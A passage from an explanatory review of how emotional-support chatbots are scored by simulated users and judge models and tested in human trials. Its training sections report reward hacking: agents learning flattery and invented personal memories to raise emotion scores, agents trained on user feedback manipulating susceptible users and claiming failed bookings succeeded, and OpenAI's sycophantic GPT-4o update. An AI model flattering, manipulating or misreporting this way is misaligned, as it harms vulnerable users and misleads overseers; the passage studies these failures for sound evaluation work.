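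In nine of the 12 combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured the related model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 points. Self-preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness and weakest for safety. Comfort is probably more like the first two, since it also depends heavily on taste. But belonging to the same family did not reliably predict favouritism. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

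To see what the human labels add, suppose a judge picks responses from a model in its own family in 60% of pairs, and the control judges pick those responses in 52%.

| | Annotators' preference for the same responses | Judge's excess | Controls' excess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 52% | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Case 2 | 60% | 0 | −8 | +8 |

In the first case, the judge overrates its relative. In the second, the judge agrees with people, and the controls underrate the relative. The final difference is the same in both because the annotators' figure cancels out when everyone rates the same pairs. So a researcher can use human labels to identify the biased judge, but only by looking at the two excesses separately before subtracting one from the other.

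The labels have limits too. One annotator labelled each pair and another person reviewed the label, so Mikhailov and colleagues can't say how often two annotators working independently would have agreed. The annotators also compared single responses on a screen, which is different from receiving one while upset.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies complaint handling, which comes closer to emotional support. Agents responded to simulated customers whose flights, hotel stays, meals or deliveries had gone wrong. Four judges from the GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families rated how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and whether the remedy was fair.

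To deal with differences in strictness and spread, Ng and colleagues first standardised the scores. They subtracted each judge's own average and divided by its standard deviation, giving a score z. A judge's relative preference for a conversation is then

d = z(this judge) − average z(other three judges)

If a judge's average d is higher for its own family's agents than for other agents, that suggests self-preference. But the calculation compares judges only with one another, so it can't measure how far any judge's ratings are from people's.

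### Couplings that involve the simulated user

When a model rates two aspects of a conversation in a single reading, that reading can influence both ratings. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*. They studied whether real people reveal more to a companion chatbot that responds well, using a judge model to rate 999 real conversations for both the chatbot's behaviour and how deeply the person opened up.

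When one call to the judge rated both the chatbot and the person, the two ratings were clearly related, with a regression coefficient of 0.490. When separate calls with no shared context rated them, the coefficient fell to 0.150, and its confidence interval included zero. With a depth rating from a separate process, the coefficient was only 0.018. Liu and colleagues conclude that shared method accounts for most of the original association.

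The users here were real, so this doesn't directly measure the coupling between a simulated user and a judge, but it shows that a model's reading of one party can affect its rating of the other. A simulated user adds another way for the same error to occur, because the model also writes the words that the judge later reads. Splitting the ratings into separate calls is easy and would remove part of the problem.

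GAUGE partly tests whether its results depend on the agent and the simulated user coming from the same model family. Bodhwani and colleagues reran all 25 agents with GPT-5.4 playing the customers instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge's ranking still matched task success almost as well (0.93 compared with 0.94), so a shared family doesn't seem to have produced the original result.

The same swap had a large effect on absolute success rates. In a smaller test, every agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different settings, some deliberately bad. The average was 32% when Sonnet 4.5 also played the customers and 21% when GPT-5.4 did. Sonnet may work better with customers that write like it does, or GPT-5.4 may play customers that are harder for any agent. Bodhwani and colleagues favour the second explanation, but a test with agents from only one family can't distinguish between them.

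A shared idea of good conversation probably matters more when comforting someone than when exchanging a pair of shoes, so the third coupling could be larger for an emotion score than these results suggest.

### When different simulated users agree

SAGE provides some evidence against a serious family bias. When four models each played the user, their rankings of the agents correlated at 0.84 to 0.94. DeepSeek-V3, the default simulated user, ranked itself twelfth of 18 agents, and it would have ranked itself higher if it gave high scores mainly for its own style.

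DeepSeek-V3 could still have a smaller preference for itself despite placing twelfth. If the other simulated users would have put it fifteenth, it gained three places by scoring itself. The relevant comparison is another difference of differences, between how much DeepSeek-V3's score improves when it replaces other models as the user and how much unrelated agents' scores improve with the same change.

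The correlations are also higher because the agents differ so widely. SAGE's scores ran from about 19 to 80, and almost any sensible simulated user would tell the best agents from the worst. In GAUGE, the judges' rankings of all 25 agents correlated with task success at 0.84 to 0.94, which happens to match the range of SAGE's correlations. Among the top 11 agents, the correlations were only 0.25 to 0.51.

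Simulated users could agree closely with one another and still disagree with people, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistaken ideas about comfort. PRIMEAPE shows a similar pattern in judges. Its five best judges, one each from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 but with the human annotators at only 0.28. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotators gave a different one. Across all 12 judges, agreement was almost the same within model families (0.30) as between them (0.29). Choosing a judge from another developer can reduce favouritism towards one agent, but it may do little about errors that models from different developers share.

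### Separate families and mixed panels

The simplest remedy is to use a different family for each role. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long personal conversations, requires this. In its main results, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the simulated user and the judge. It is also one of the 17 agents, so in that case one model plays all three roles.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user and judge share a model. As a check, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejudge 46 of the conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.6's empathy score fell by 61 points and Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 31. Gong and colleagues describe the result as a general downward shift that leaves the ranking of the agents intact. But in the full results, all the agents' empathy averages lie within about 20 points of one another, so changes this uneven could easily reorder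 them.

DeepSeek's model gave both Gemini agents in the check higher empathy scores than Gemini's own model had, which is the opposite of what self-preference by Gemini would produce. But there were only about four conversations per combination of agent and persona set, so much of this difference may be chance. The check also replaced only the judge, not the simulated user, so any misreading of emotion that Gemini had put into the user's messages remained.

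Keeping model families strictly separate across roles is hard when a benchmark covers every major developer. The replacement judge, a DeepSeek model, also had to score the DeepSeek models among the agents.

Using judges from different model families reduces the effect of any one judge's bias toward its own family. If one of three judges gives its own family a bonus of 0.6 points, the average rises by only 0.2. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judges make. In GAUGE, the best single judge and the average of four judges each chose the less successful agent in 27 of 87 close pairs. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the top five judges matched the annotators slightly less well than the best single judge did, and a vote of all 12 did worse.

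Leaving some close pairs unranked worked better. When Bodhwani and colleagues excluded close pairs whose score gap was within the range of sampling noise, the error rate on the remaining pairs fell to 14.8%, but the judge ranked fewer than half of the close pairs. For a developer, a tie between two agents may be the right result and a good reason to test both with people.

### Separating quality from severity

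Dropping a judge whenever it would score its own family, another apparently obvious fix, can backfire, as Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *CompanionBench*. Their benchmark has 28 agents talk to simulated users in English and Chinese, with judges from the DeepSeek, Claude and GPT families. They estimated self-preference at 0.21 points in English and 0.279 in Chinese, on a scale from 1 to 10. But the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 0.95 points in English, so an agent's score depends heavily on which judge is dropped.

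Suppose four agents all deserve a score of 7.50 and no judge favours its own family. In this example, the GPT judge scores 0.40 above the panel's average, the DeepSeek judge 0.15 above it and the Claude judge 0.55 below it.

| Agent's family | Judges left after the exclusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT and DeepSeek | 7.78 |
| GPT | DeepSeek and Claude | 7.30 |
| DeepSeek | GPT and Claude | 7.43 |
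| Another family | All three | 7.50 |

The Claude agent now leads the GPT agent by 0.48 points, only because the strictest judge no longer scores it. This lead is more than twice the self-preference that the exclusion was meant to remove. On CompanionBench's English leaderboard, the top 14 agents are all within 0.5 points of each other.

Liu and colleagues separate the two influences with a model from educational testing, where some examiners mark more harshly than others:

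scoreᵢⱼ = θᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the quality of agent i, βⱼ is how far judge j tends to score above or below the panel, and εᵢⱼ is everything else. The β values average zero. In the example, the Claude agent's two remaining judges have an average β of 0.275. Subtracting that from the agent's unrounded score of 7.775 gives 7.50 again.

In CompanionBench, the judges score all the agents, including those from their own model family. With a complete set of scores, the estimate of θ is the agent's average across the panel. Any self-preference remains in that average at a third of its original size, because the statistical model has no term for favouritism. A developer could remove more of it by excluding same-family scores and then correcting the rest for severity.

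CompanionBench's statistical model adjusts for each judge's strictness but assumes that a judge is equally strict with every model it scores. The Claude judge was stricter with Chinese open-weight models than that assumption allows, and a single strictness parameter, β, can't correct for this. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so its quality estimate, θ, is based only on the judgments of three language models.

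### Keeping the order and keeping the scale

Changing the simulated user raises a separate problem because it also changes the conversations. In the disclosure-gate study, Liu and colleagues replaced CompanionBench's simulated user with several alternatives, keeping the same judge, 12 agents and 100 personas. The original simulated user is a model trained to hold back its deeper troubles until the agent has earned its trust.

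They accept a replacement only if it is order-preserving, meaning the old and new rankings have a rank correlation of at least 0.95, and scale-stable, meaning no agent's score changes detectably. Three of the replacements show why a developer should check both conditions.

| New simulated user | Rank correlation with the original | Change in scores | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trained model | 0.993 | None detected | Both |
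| Smaller trained model | 0.853 | None detected | Scale only |
| GPT-5.1 with a prompt | 0.972 | Every agent up, by 0.521 points | Order only |

The original was also rerun with a new random seed to measure chance variation. The two rankings correlated at 0.986, and no agent moved by more than one place.

GPT-5.1 would pass any check based only on the ranking. A developer choosing the best of the 12 agents could safely substitute it for the original. But if the developer switched to GPT-5.1 between two tests, an unchanged agent would seem to have improved by half a point. A minimum score for release would also become easier to reach.

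Liu and colleagues cite work by Naous and colleagues (2026) in which replacing the simulated user changed a strong assistant's score by 17.2 percentage points. That result comes from outside emotional support, but it means a score is hard to interpret without knowing which model played the user.

The smaller trained model has the opposite problem, since its scores looked stable but the agents' ranking changed. Changes too small to detect in any one agent's score can still reorder agents whose scores are close. A test for "no detectable change" is also easier to pass with fewer conversations, so a developer should decide in advance how large a change would matter and run enough conversations to detect it. Liu and colleagues did not set their two conditions in advance.

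Both conditions compare one simulation with another. If the original simulated user is wrong about people, a replacement that meets both conditions will be wrong in the same way. Liu and colleagues say they have no evidence on whether their judge's scores agree with how people feel.

### A small crossed design

A developer can look for all three couplings at once by using an agent, a simulated user and a judge from each of two model families. The judge has to be separate from the simulated user, so SAGE's built-in score can't be used. Pairing each agent with each simulated user produces four sets of conversations, and both judges rate every set. In this invented example, the families are A and B, and the scores run from 0 to 100.

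| Agent | Simulated user | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 71 | 55 |
| A | B | 71 | 59 |
| B | A | 65 | 61 |
| B | B | 73 | 73 |

If the developer had tested with only family A, agent A would have won 71 to 65. With only family B, agent B would have won 73 to 59. Averaged over all four combinations of simulated user and judge, agent B leads 68 to 64.

The estimate of each coupling is the average of the four scores in which the two roles share a family, minus the average of the four in which they don't.

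| Coupling | Same family | Different families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and judge | 69 | 63 | +6 |
| Simulated user and judge | 67 | 65 | +2 |
| Agent and simulated user | 68 | 64 | +4 |

General differences in strictness don't affect these results, because each judge and each simulated user appears equally often on both sides of the comparison. The difference-of-differences formula gives 12 points for agent and judge rather than 6, because it adds the two judges' biases together. Splitting the 12 points evenly assumes that the judges are equally biased, but judge A could be responsible for all 12. Adding agents from a third, unrelated family would help to show whether a judge scores its own family's agents above all others or only scores one competitor's agents lower.

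The +2 in the second row shows only that judges give slightly higher scores when the simulated user comes from their own family. It doesn't show whether a simulated user and judge from the same family reinforce each other's mistakes about which agent is better. The developer can check that by comparing how much agent B's lead over agent A changes with each simulated user when judge B replaces judge A. The lead goes from −6 to +6 with simulated user A and from +2 to +14 with simulated user B. Both changes are 12 points, so there is no sign of reinforcement here. If the second change had been 20, the choice of judge would have mattered more with simulated user B, and the developer would need to find out why.

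Differences of a few points could also be due to chance. Before interpreting them, the developer should rerun at least one combination with a new random seed. The developer should also calculate the margins of error by scenario, because all the combinations use the same scenarios.

If both families overrate the same kind of comfort, all eight scores contain the error, and subtracting one score from another won't reveal it. The developer could recruit people to talk to agents A and B and rate their own mood before and after. Agent B's 4-point lead suggests that people who talk to B will feel better than people who talk to A, and these ratings could show whether that is wrong.

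## What happens when an agent is trained on the score

A developer can use an emotion score to train an agent as well as to test one. The agent talks to simulated users repeatedly, and after each round a training algorithm makes it more likely to give the kinds of reply that led to high scores. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small open-weight model this way, using SAGE's simulated users and score. The team works at Tencent and includes several of SAGE's designers.

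### How RLVER works

Each conversation starts from one of 500 training scenarios, built the same way as SAGE's test scenarios. The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. Its prompt describes the user as a friend, and its task is to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. DeepSeek-V3 plays the friend and keeps the score, as in SAGE. The paper gives the maximum conversation length as ten turns in one place and eight in another.

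The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100:

r = e_T / 100

If the woman who quarrelled with her sister ends the conversation at 52, the agent's reward is 0.52.

The training algorithm then compares the reward of 0.52 with a baseline. Wang and colleagues tried two algorithms, GRPO and PPO. GRPO runs four conversations from the same scenario and compares each reward with the group's average. If the rewards are 0.30, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.73, the average is 0.50, so GRPO makes the replies in the last two conversations more likely and those in the first two less likely. PPO runs one conversation and compares its reward with a prediction of the reward the agent would usually get. With each algorithm, Wang and colleagues trained one version of the agent that wrote out its reasoning before every reply and one that didn't.

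| Agent | Emotional support score | Ended at the ceiling | Ended at the floor | Everyday chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), for comparison | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |

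The best version's score on emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, almost level with GPT-4o's. Its scores in mathematics, coding and following instructions changed by less than two points. Its score on everyday chat, which it was not trained on, rose from 37.8 to 62.1, a little over a third of the gain on emotional support.

DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulated user in both training and evaluation. The 100 test scenarios were new to the agent, but they used the same eight hidden intentions, and the same model determined how each reply made the simulated user feel. The score of 79.2 therefore shows that the agent learned to please DeepSeek-V3's characters, including ones that weren't in its training, but it doesn't show whether the agent would please people.

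### What "verifiable" means

RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". The term "verifiable rewards" comes from training on mathematics, where a program can compare the agent's answer with a known solution. Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable because the simulated user follows fixed reasoning steps to derive every change in it from the persona, the conversation and the character's goals. They contrast this with a learned reward model, which outputs a number without an explanation. They kept the term when they presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

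The reasoning steps make the score easier to inspect. A developer can read why the woman's score rose by 9 after the third reply and check that the changes add up to 52. But there is no known solution to compare the 9 with. The 9 is the judgment of DeepSeek-V3, which is itself a learned model.

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 adds exactly 6 points every time an agent tells the woman that she did nothing wrong. The reward would be perfectly reliable, and anyone could reproduce it, but it would still be wrong if hearing this made real people feel no better or left them less willing to make up with their sisters. Wang and colleagues cite SAGE's correlations as evidence that the score tracks feelings, but those correlations compare DeepSeek-V3's ratings with one another.

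### Why training widens the gap

A score that is somewhat wrong about people can be good enough for choosing among existing agents. Training an agent on it is riskier, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that it rewards by mistake.

Suppose an agent can both understand and flatter the user. Each unit of understanding adds 3 points to the emotion score, and each unit of flattery adds 5. But when real people rate how much better off they are a week later, each unit of understanding adds 3 points and each unit of flattery subtracts 1. The first four rows of the table are ordinary agents, and the last three show what happens when a developer trains agent A on the emotion score.

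| Agent | Understanding | Flattery | Emotion score | Benefit to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 17 | 11 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 28 | 16 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 34 | 22 |
| A after 5 rounds | 5 | 6 | 45 | 9 |
| A after 10 rounds | 8 | 11 | 79 | 13 |
| A after 14 rounds | 8 | 15 | 99 | 9 |

The score ranks the four ordinary agents in the right order, and its correlation with the benefit to people is 0.99. It works this well because these agents differ mostly in understanding and hardly at all in flattery.

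Each round of training increases both behaviours in proportion to how much they raise the score, so understanding grows by 0.6 and flattery by 1. After ten rounds, agent A's score is more than twice agent D's, but people would be better off with D. The example also assumes that a small model can't get beyond 8 units of understanding. Once it reaches that limit, only flattery can grow, and the score keeps rising while the benefit falls.

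The numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears in subjects where someone can check the answers. *Reward Under Attack*, a study of models that grade mathematical reasoning, reports that models trained to earn high grades from them received almost perfect scores while getting under 4% of the mathematics right.

A validation study of ordinary agents therefore can't show that the score is accurate for an agent trained on it. Zhu and colleagues had people talk to pairs of the 15 models on EIBench's leaderboard and choose the better one, collecting more than 4,000 judgments. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 with one simulated user's ranking and at 0.70 with another's. This is some of the better evidence for simulated users, but the comparison left out the models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the benchmark.

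### The case that RLVER's agent learned empathy

Wang and colleagues argue that varied simulated users limit this kind of exploitation, called *reward hacking*. If every character wanted the same thing, the agent could learn one trick and use it on everyone. In RLVER, 66 of the 500 training characters want to hear that they were not at fault, but another 66 want help reflecting on what they did, and always agreeing with them would probably lower the agent's score.

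The argument is sound for tricks that work on only some characters, but weaker for tricks that exploit a habit of DeepSeek-V3, which plays all 500 characters. An agent could also learn to recognise the characters who want agreement and flatter only them.

The paper also reports that the rising scores didn't simply come from longer replies, which rules out one common shortcut. In a count of the agent's strategies during training, praise and "deep empathy" became much more common, while advice and analysis stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy.

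An agent that had learned to flatter would also give more praise. The "deep empathy" category includes agreeing with the user's view and telling stories from the supporter's own life. One example in the labelling instructions is a supporter who recalls crying under a quilt in the last year of high school. A language model would have to invent such a memory. A simulated user may still find it comforting, and so may a person who doesn't stop to think about it. DeepSeek-V3 did the labelling, and the published curves don't separate these stories from other kinds of empathy.

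Agents trained without the reasoning step provide a more direct sign that the reward is too generous. Their scores rose from 13.3 to 61.7 and 68.3, but Wang and colleagues observed that they tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you". If the observation is right, DeepSeek-V3's characters give high scores to replies that the researchers consider short on empathy for the particular situation.

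### Tests with other simulated users

An agent that has learned only to exploit one simulated user should do worse with another. RLVER partly tests this with a harder version of its simulated user, which is more reserved and responds well only to replies that address its hidden intention. Its emotion score rose after 33.1% of a sample of replies, compared with 52.4% for the standard version. The best agent's score fell from 79.2 with the standard version to 59.6 with the harder one.

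Wang and colleagues don't give the untrained model's score with the harder user, so it is unclear how much of its gain the trained agent kept. The harder user was the same model as the standard one, DeepSeek-V3, with different instructions, so the two probably share many habits.

Training with the harder user didn't help either. The resulting agent scored 66.4 with the standard user and 44.7 with the harder one, less than the agent trained with the easier one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak agent learns little from a user who is almost never pleased. A developer therefore can't fix a lenient simulated user just by making it stricter.

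*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER's agents with hostile simulated users, who might deny what they had said earlier, escalate, or press for unconditional validation. The best RLVER agent scored 0.963 and none of its conversations collapsed, while the untrained model of the same size scored 0.761. So the training helped with hostile users as well as cooperative ones.

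Training raised the agent's score but did not significantly improve how well it tracked the user's emotional state, which the same study measured separately. This is consistent with an agent that has learned what tends to raise the score rather than how to read the user. However, an agent might track feelings without showing it in its replies, and S K and colleagues limit their conclusion to this family of simulators.

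Changing the model behind the simulated user is a stronger test. Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, then also tested them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in that role. EIBench scores range from −100 to +100.

| Agent | Simulated user in the test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Max (used in training) | −22.4 | +22.4 | 44.8 |
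| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −23.7 | +16.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Max (used in training) | +3.4 | +28.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.8 | +18.9 | 13.1 |

The smaller model kept about 90% of its gain, but the larger one kept only about half. The larger model scored higher than all 15 models on the leaderboard with the simulated user it had trained on, but lower than seven of them when DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated the user.

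For the smaller model, the difference between the two simulated users was largest in the support scenes, at 9.1 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that comfort and warmth are more subjective than admitting a mistake or holding a boundary, so the two simulated users may judge them differently. If so, an agent is most likely to learn the preferences of the particular model it trained with in scenes that call for emotional support.

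The trained models also gained about 12 points on SAGE, while RLVER's agent gained 66 by training with SAGE's own simulated user. The gap can't be attributed to the simulated user alone, because the two studies used different base models and only a quarter of EIBench's training scenes are about support.

A language model played the user in all of these tests, so an agent that exploits a mistake shared by DeepSeek and Qwen would pass.

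### Agents that learn whom to manipulate

An earlier experiment showed how badly an agent can behave when some users reward bad behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In most settings, the same model also produced the ratings.

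The agent started out well behaved. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage harmful choices that users were already leaning towards, and to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations susceptible, meaning they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The agent learned to recognise these users from their background information and manipulated them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

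If an agent gained 40 extra points with 2% of its users by manipulating them, its average score would rise by only 0.8 points. Such a small change would be easy to miss, and an increase would not cause alarm.

The obvious safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the agent stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

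Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are. The researchers did not test real users, partly because doing so would have been costly and ethically difficult. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on human annotators' approval learned to mislead the annotators on factual and coding questions. The Llama model is also old and small by current standards, though Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

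### Changing the reward

Some later work tries to improve the reward. RLVER's formula for individual turns uses the current emotion score, which depends heavily on what came before. A clumsy reply that takes the woman from 80 to 74 gets 0.74, while an excellent reply that takes her from 20 to 30 gets only 0.30. *MICA* (2026), which turns EMPA's three unmet needs into a training reward, avoids this problem by rewarding the change after each reply. This makes it easier for the algorithm to identify which replies helped, but if the score wrongly rises after flattery, the agent will also learn flattery faster.

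In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report reward hacking while training a companion chatbot. One of their reward models judged whether a reply sounded human. When they trained this model on isolated replies, the chatbot learned to produce replies that sounded human but didn't fit the conversation. They fixed this by including the conversation in the reward model's training, along with examples in which they had swapped the user's last message for one from elsewhere. Flattery is harder to notice than these ill-fitting replies because it usually fits the conversation.

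A developer can also keep the evaluation separate from the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent against one grader and evaluate it with a panel of three judges from other model families. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the panel's don't, the agent is probably exploiting the grader.

Before training starts, human ratings can catch some of the errors that the panel shares with the grader. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of about 1,000 cases for testing automatic empathy scorers. Its response pairs are similar in length and contain fewer stock apologies and reassurances, so a scorer that relies on such phrases should do badly. The ratings come from a user study in which people judged prepared responses, so they can expose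 a scorer that counts warmth as empathy, but they can't show that a response would comfort the person it was written for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o led SAGE's first leaderboard. A month later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days for being sycophantic. This doesn't show that SAGE ranked a sycophantic model first, because the March and April versions were different and SAGE's published results don't include the April one.

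According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

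Before release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

The episode doesn't show that the March version was sycophantic or that SAGE favours sycophancy. OpenAI says it returned to the previous version, which it describes as more balanced, but doesn't give that version's date. If it was the March version, which led SAGE, then OpenAI judged it less sycophantic than the version that replaced it. By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had overtaken GPT-4o on SAGE with a score of 82.4.

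The episode is better evidence about rewards based on immediate approval. The thumbs-up ratings came from real people, so replacing simulated users with real ones would not by itself have prevented the problem. In PRISM-X, too, people tended to rank more sycophantic replies higher. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". A SAGE score is also short-term, since it doesn't measure anything after the conversation ends.

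A developer could easily test whether SAGE rewards sycophancy by running an agent and a copy instructed to flatter and agree through the same scenarios, including some in which the background story makes clear that the character was at fault. If the flattering copy scores higher, training on the score will probably make the agent more sycophantic.

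## How to measure the effect in people, and what trials have found

To find out whether an agent helps people, a developer has to ask real people more than once, and even that isn't enough. Suppose 100 people as upset as the woman who quarrelled with her sister use an agent for a month, and the 70 who answer the final questionnaire feel better than at the start. Many of them would have felt better by then even without the agent. Some may have exaggerated to please the researchers, and the 30 who stopped answering may include people the agent made feel worse. Each step of a well-designed trial deals with at least one of these explanations.

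| Step | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Rate mood just before and just after each conversation | The person was already in that mood |
| Give the same questionnaires weeks apart | A brief lift looks like a lasting change |
| Randomly assign people to the agent or a control group | They would have improved anyway |
| Give the control group something similar to do | Attention, hope or politeness raised the ratings |
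| Measure again after use ends | The benefit lasts only as long as the use |
| Try to reach everyone who started | The people it failed have dropped out |

### Choosing the outcome and the time span

The time between measurements depends on the outcome being studied. To measure momentary mood, researchers need a rating before each conversation as well as after it, because someone who goes from 30 to 55 has gained more than someone who goes from 68 to 70, despite ending lower. To measure wellbeing, they give a questionnaire such as the WHO-5 at the start and again several weeks later.

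Researchers should also register their main outcome before they see any data. If they test 12 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

Asking people at the end whether the agent helped is a poor substitute for measuring before and after. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, for three weeks. Those who saw it as more humanlike believed more strongly that it had helped their social lives, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.71. But how humanlike they found it had no significant relationship with their scores on a social health questionnaire.

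### Improvement without the agent

Most people eventually get over a breakup, so a breakup chatbot will seem to work if researchers wait long enough. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) controlled for this by randomly assigning 254 adults to a chatbot called overit or to surveys only. In a single conversation of about 20 minutes, the chatbot asked what had happened, picked out a belief such as "I'm not good enough", and helped the person question it. Participants filled in a 16-item scale of breakup distress before the session, a week later and, in an exploratory follow-up, about 36 days later.

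| Time since the session | Average fall in distress, chatbot | Average fall, surveys only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.23 | 3.68 | 5.55 |
| About 36 days | 9.84 | 7.26 | 2.58 |

Distress fell by almost ten points among people who used the chatbot and stayed that low for at least a month. By then, it had fallen about three quarters as much among people who never used it, so a trial without a control group would have overstated the chatbot's effect. The difference between the groups shrank from 0.70 standard deviations to 0.26, mostly because the control group caught up. The chatbot may mainly have sped up an improvement that would have happened anyway, which would still have spared people some weeks of distress.

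The control group likely improved partly because of *regression to the mean*. A questionnaire score depends partly on how someone usually feels and partly on the particular day. People are more likely to join a study about distress on a bad day, so their next score will tend to be closer to their usual one. The passage of time probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the breakups had happened 18 months earlier on average, and a sudden recovery within a week would be surprising.

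The size of this effect is easy to estimate if everyone comes from one population:

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

Here r is the correlation between two measurements of the same people. Suppose the average wellbeing score is 60, r is 0.8, and a developer recruits people who score 40. Their expected second score is 60 + 0.8 × (40 − 60) = 44, a gain of four points without any treatment.

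*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) may have this problem. In the trial, 60 adults used one of two stress-support chatbots for four weeks. One chatbot also used data from a smart ring that the person wore. On a stress questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, the ring group's score fell from 23.9 to 20.5 and the other group's from 22.4 to 21.6. The ring group's fall was statistically significant, but the difference between the groups' trends wasn't. The ring group had started out more stressed, and its fall was clearest among women and people with master's degrees, the two subgroups in which its starting scores were significantly higher than the other group's.

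The researchers didn't assign people at random. Assignment depended on which flyer people had answered, ring availability, and quotas. Regression to the mean still occurs under random assignment, but it is about equal in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare them.

### Giving the control group something to do

A control group that only fills in surveys accounts for recovery and regression to the mean, but not for participants' politeness or hope. People who have used a chatbot for three weeks know what the researchers would like to hear. The new daily activity and the attention might also improve anyone's mood. An *active control* gives the comparison group a similar activity without the ingredient the researchers want to test.

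A very small study shows why the choice of control matters. *Moodie* (Tsai, Cherng and Liao, 2026) tested a chatbot built to reduce fear of missing out, the anxiety that others are having rewarding experiences without you. For a week, 10 people used it and 11 used ordinary GPT-4o. Scores for fear of missing out fell significantly, and by about as much with GPT-4o as with the purpose-built chatbot, even though participants described GPT-4o as formal and lacking emotional depth and felt more connected to the purpose-built one. Without the GPT-4o group, readers would probably have credited the drop to the purpose-built chatbot's coping strategies.

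It is still unclear whether either chatbot helped. Tsai and colleagues recruited only people who scored above 3 out of 5, so regression to the mean could explain some of the fall in their scores. A third group without a chatbot would have shown how much.

The study was also too small to show that the two chatbots were equally good. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. With 10 or 11 people per group, d would have to be about 1.2, far larger than most effects reported in chatbot trials. To detect a difference of 0.3, each group would need about 180 people.

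Guingrich and Graziano used a better control. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Both activities involved typing alone on a device, and participants sent screenshots to prove they had done them. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a greater wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

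About 78 people in each group finished, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. So the trial is evidence against companion chatbots having a large effect on loneliness, but it could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

### People who stop answering

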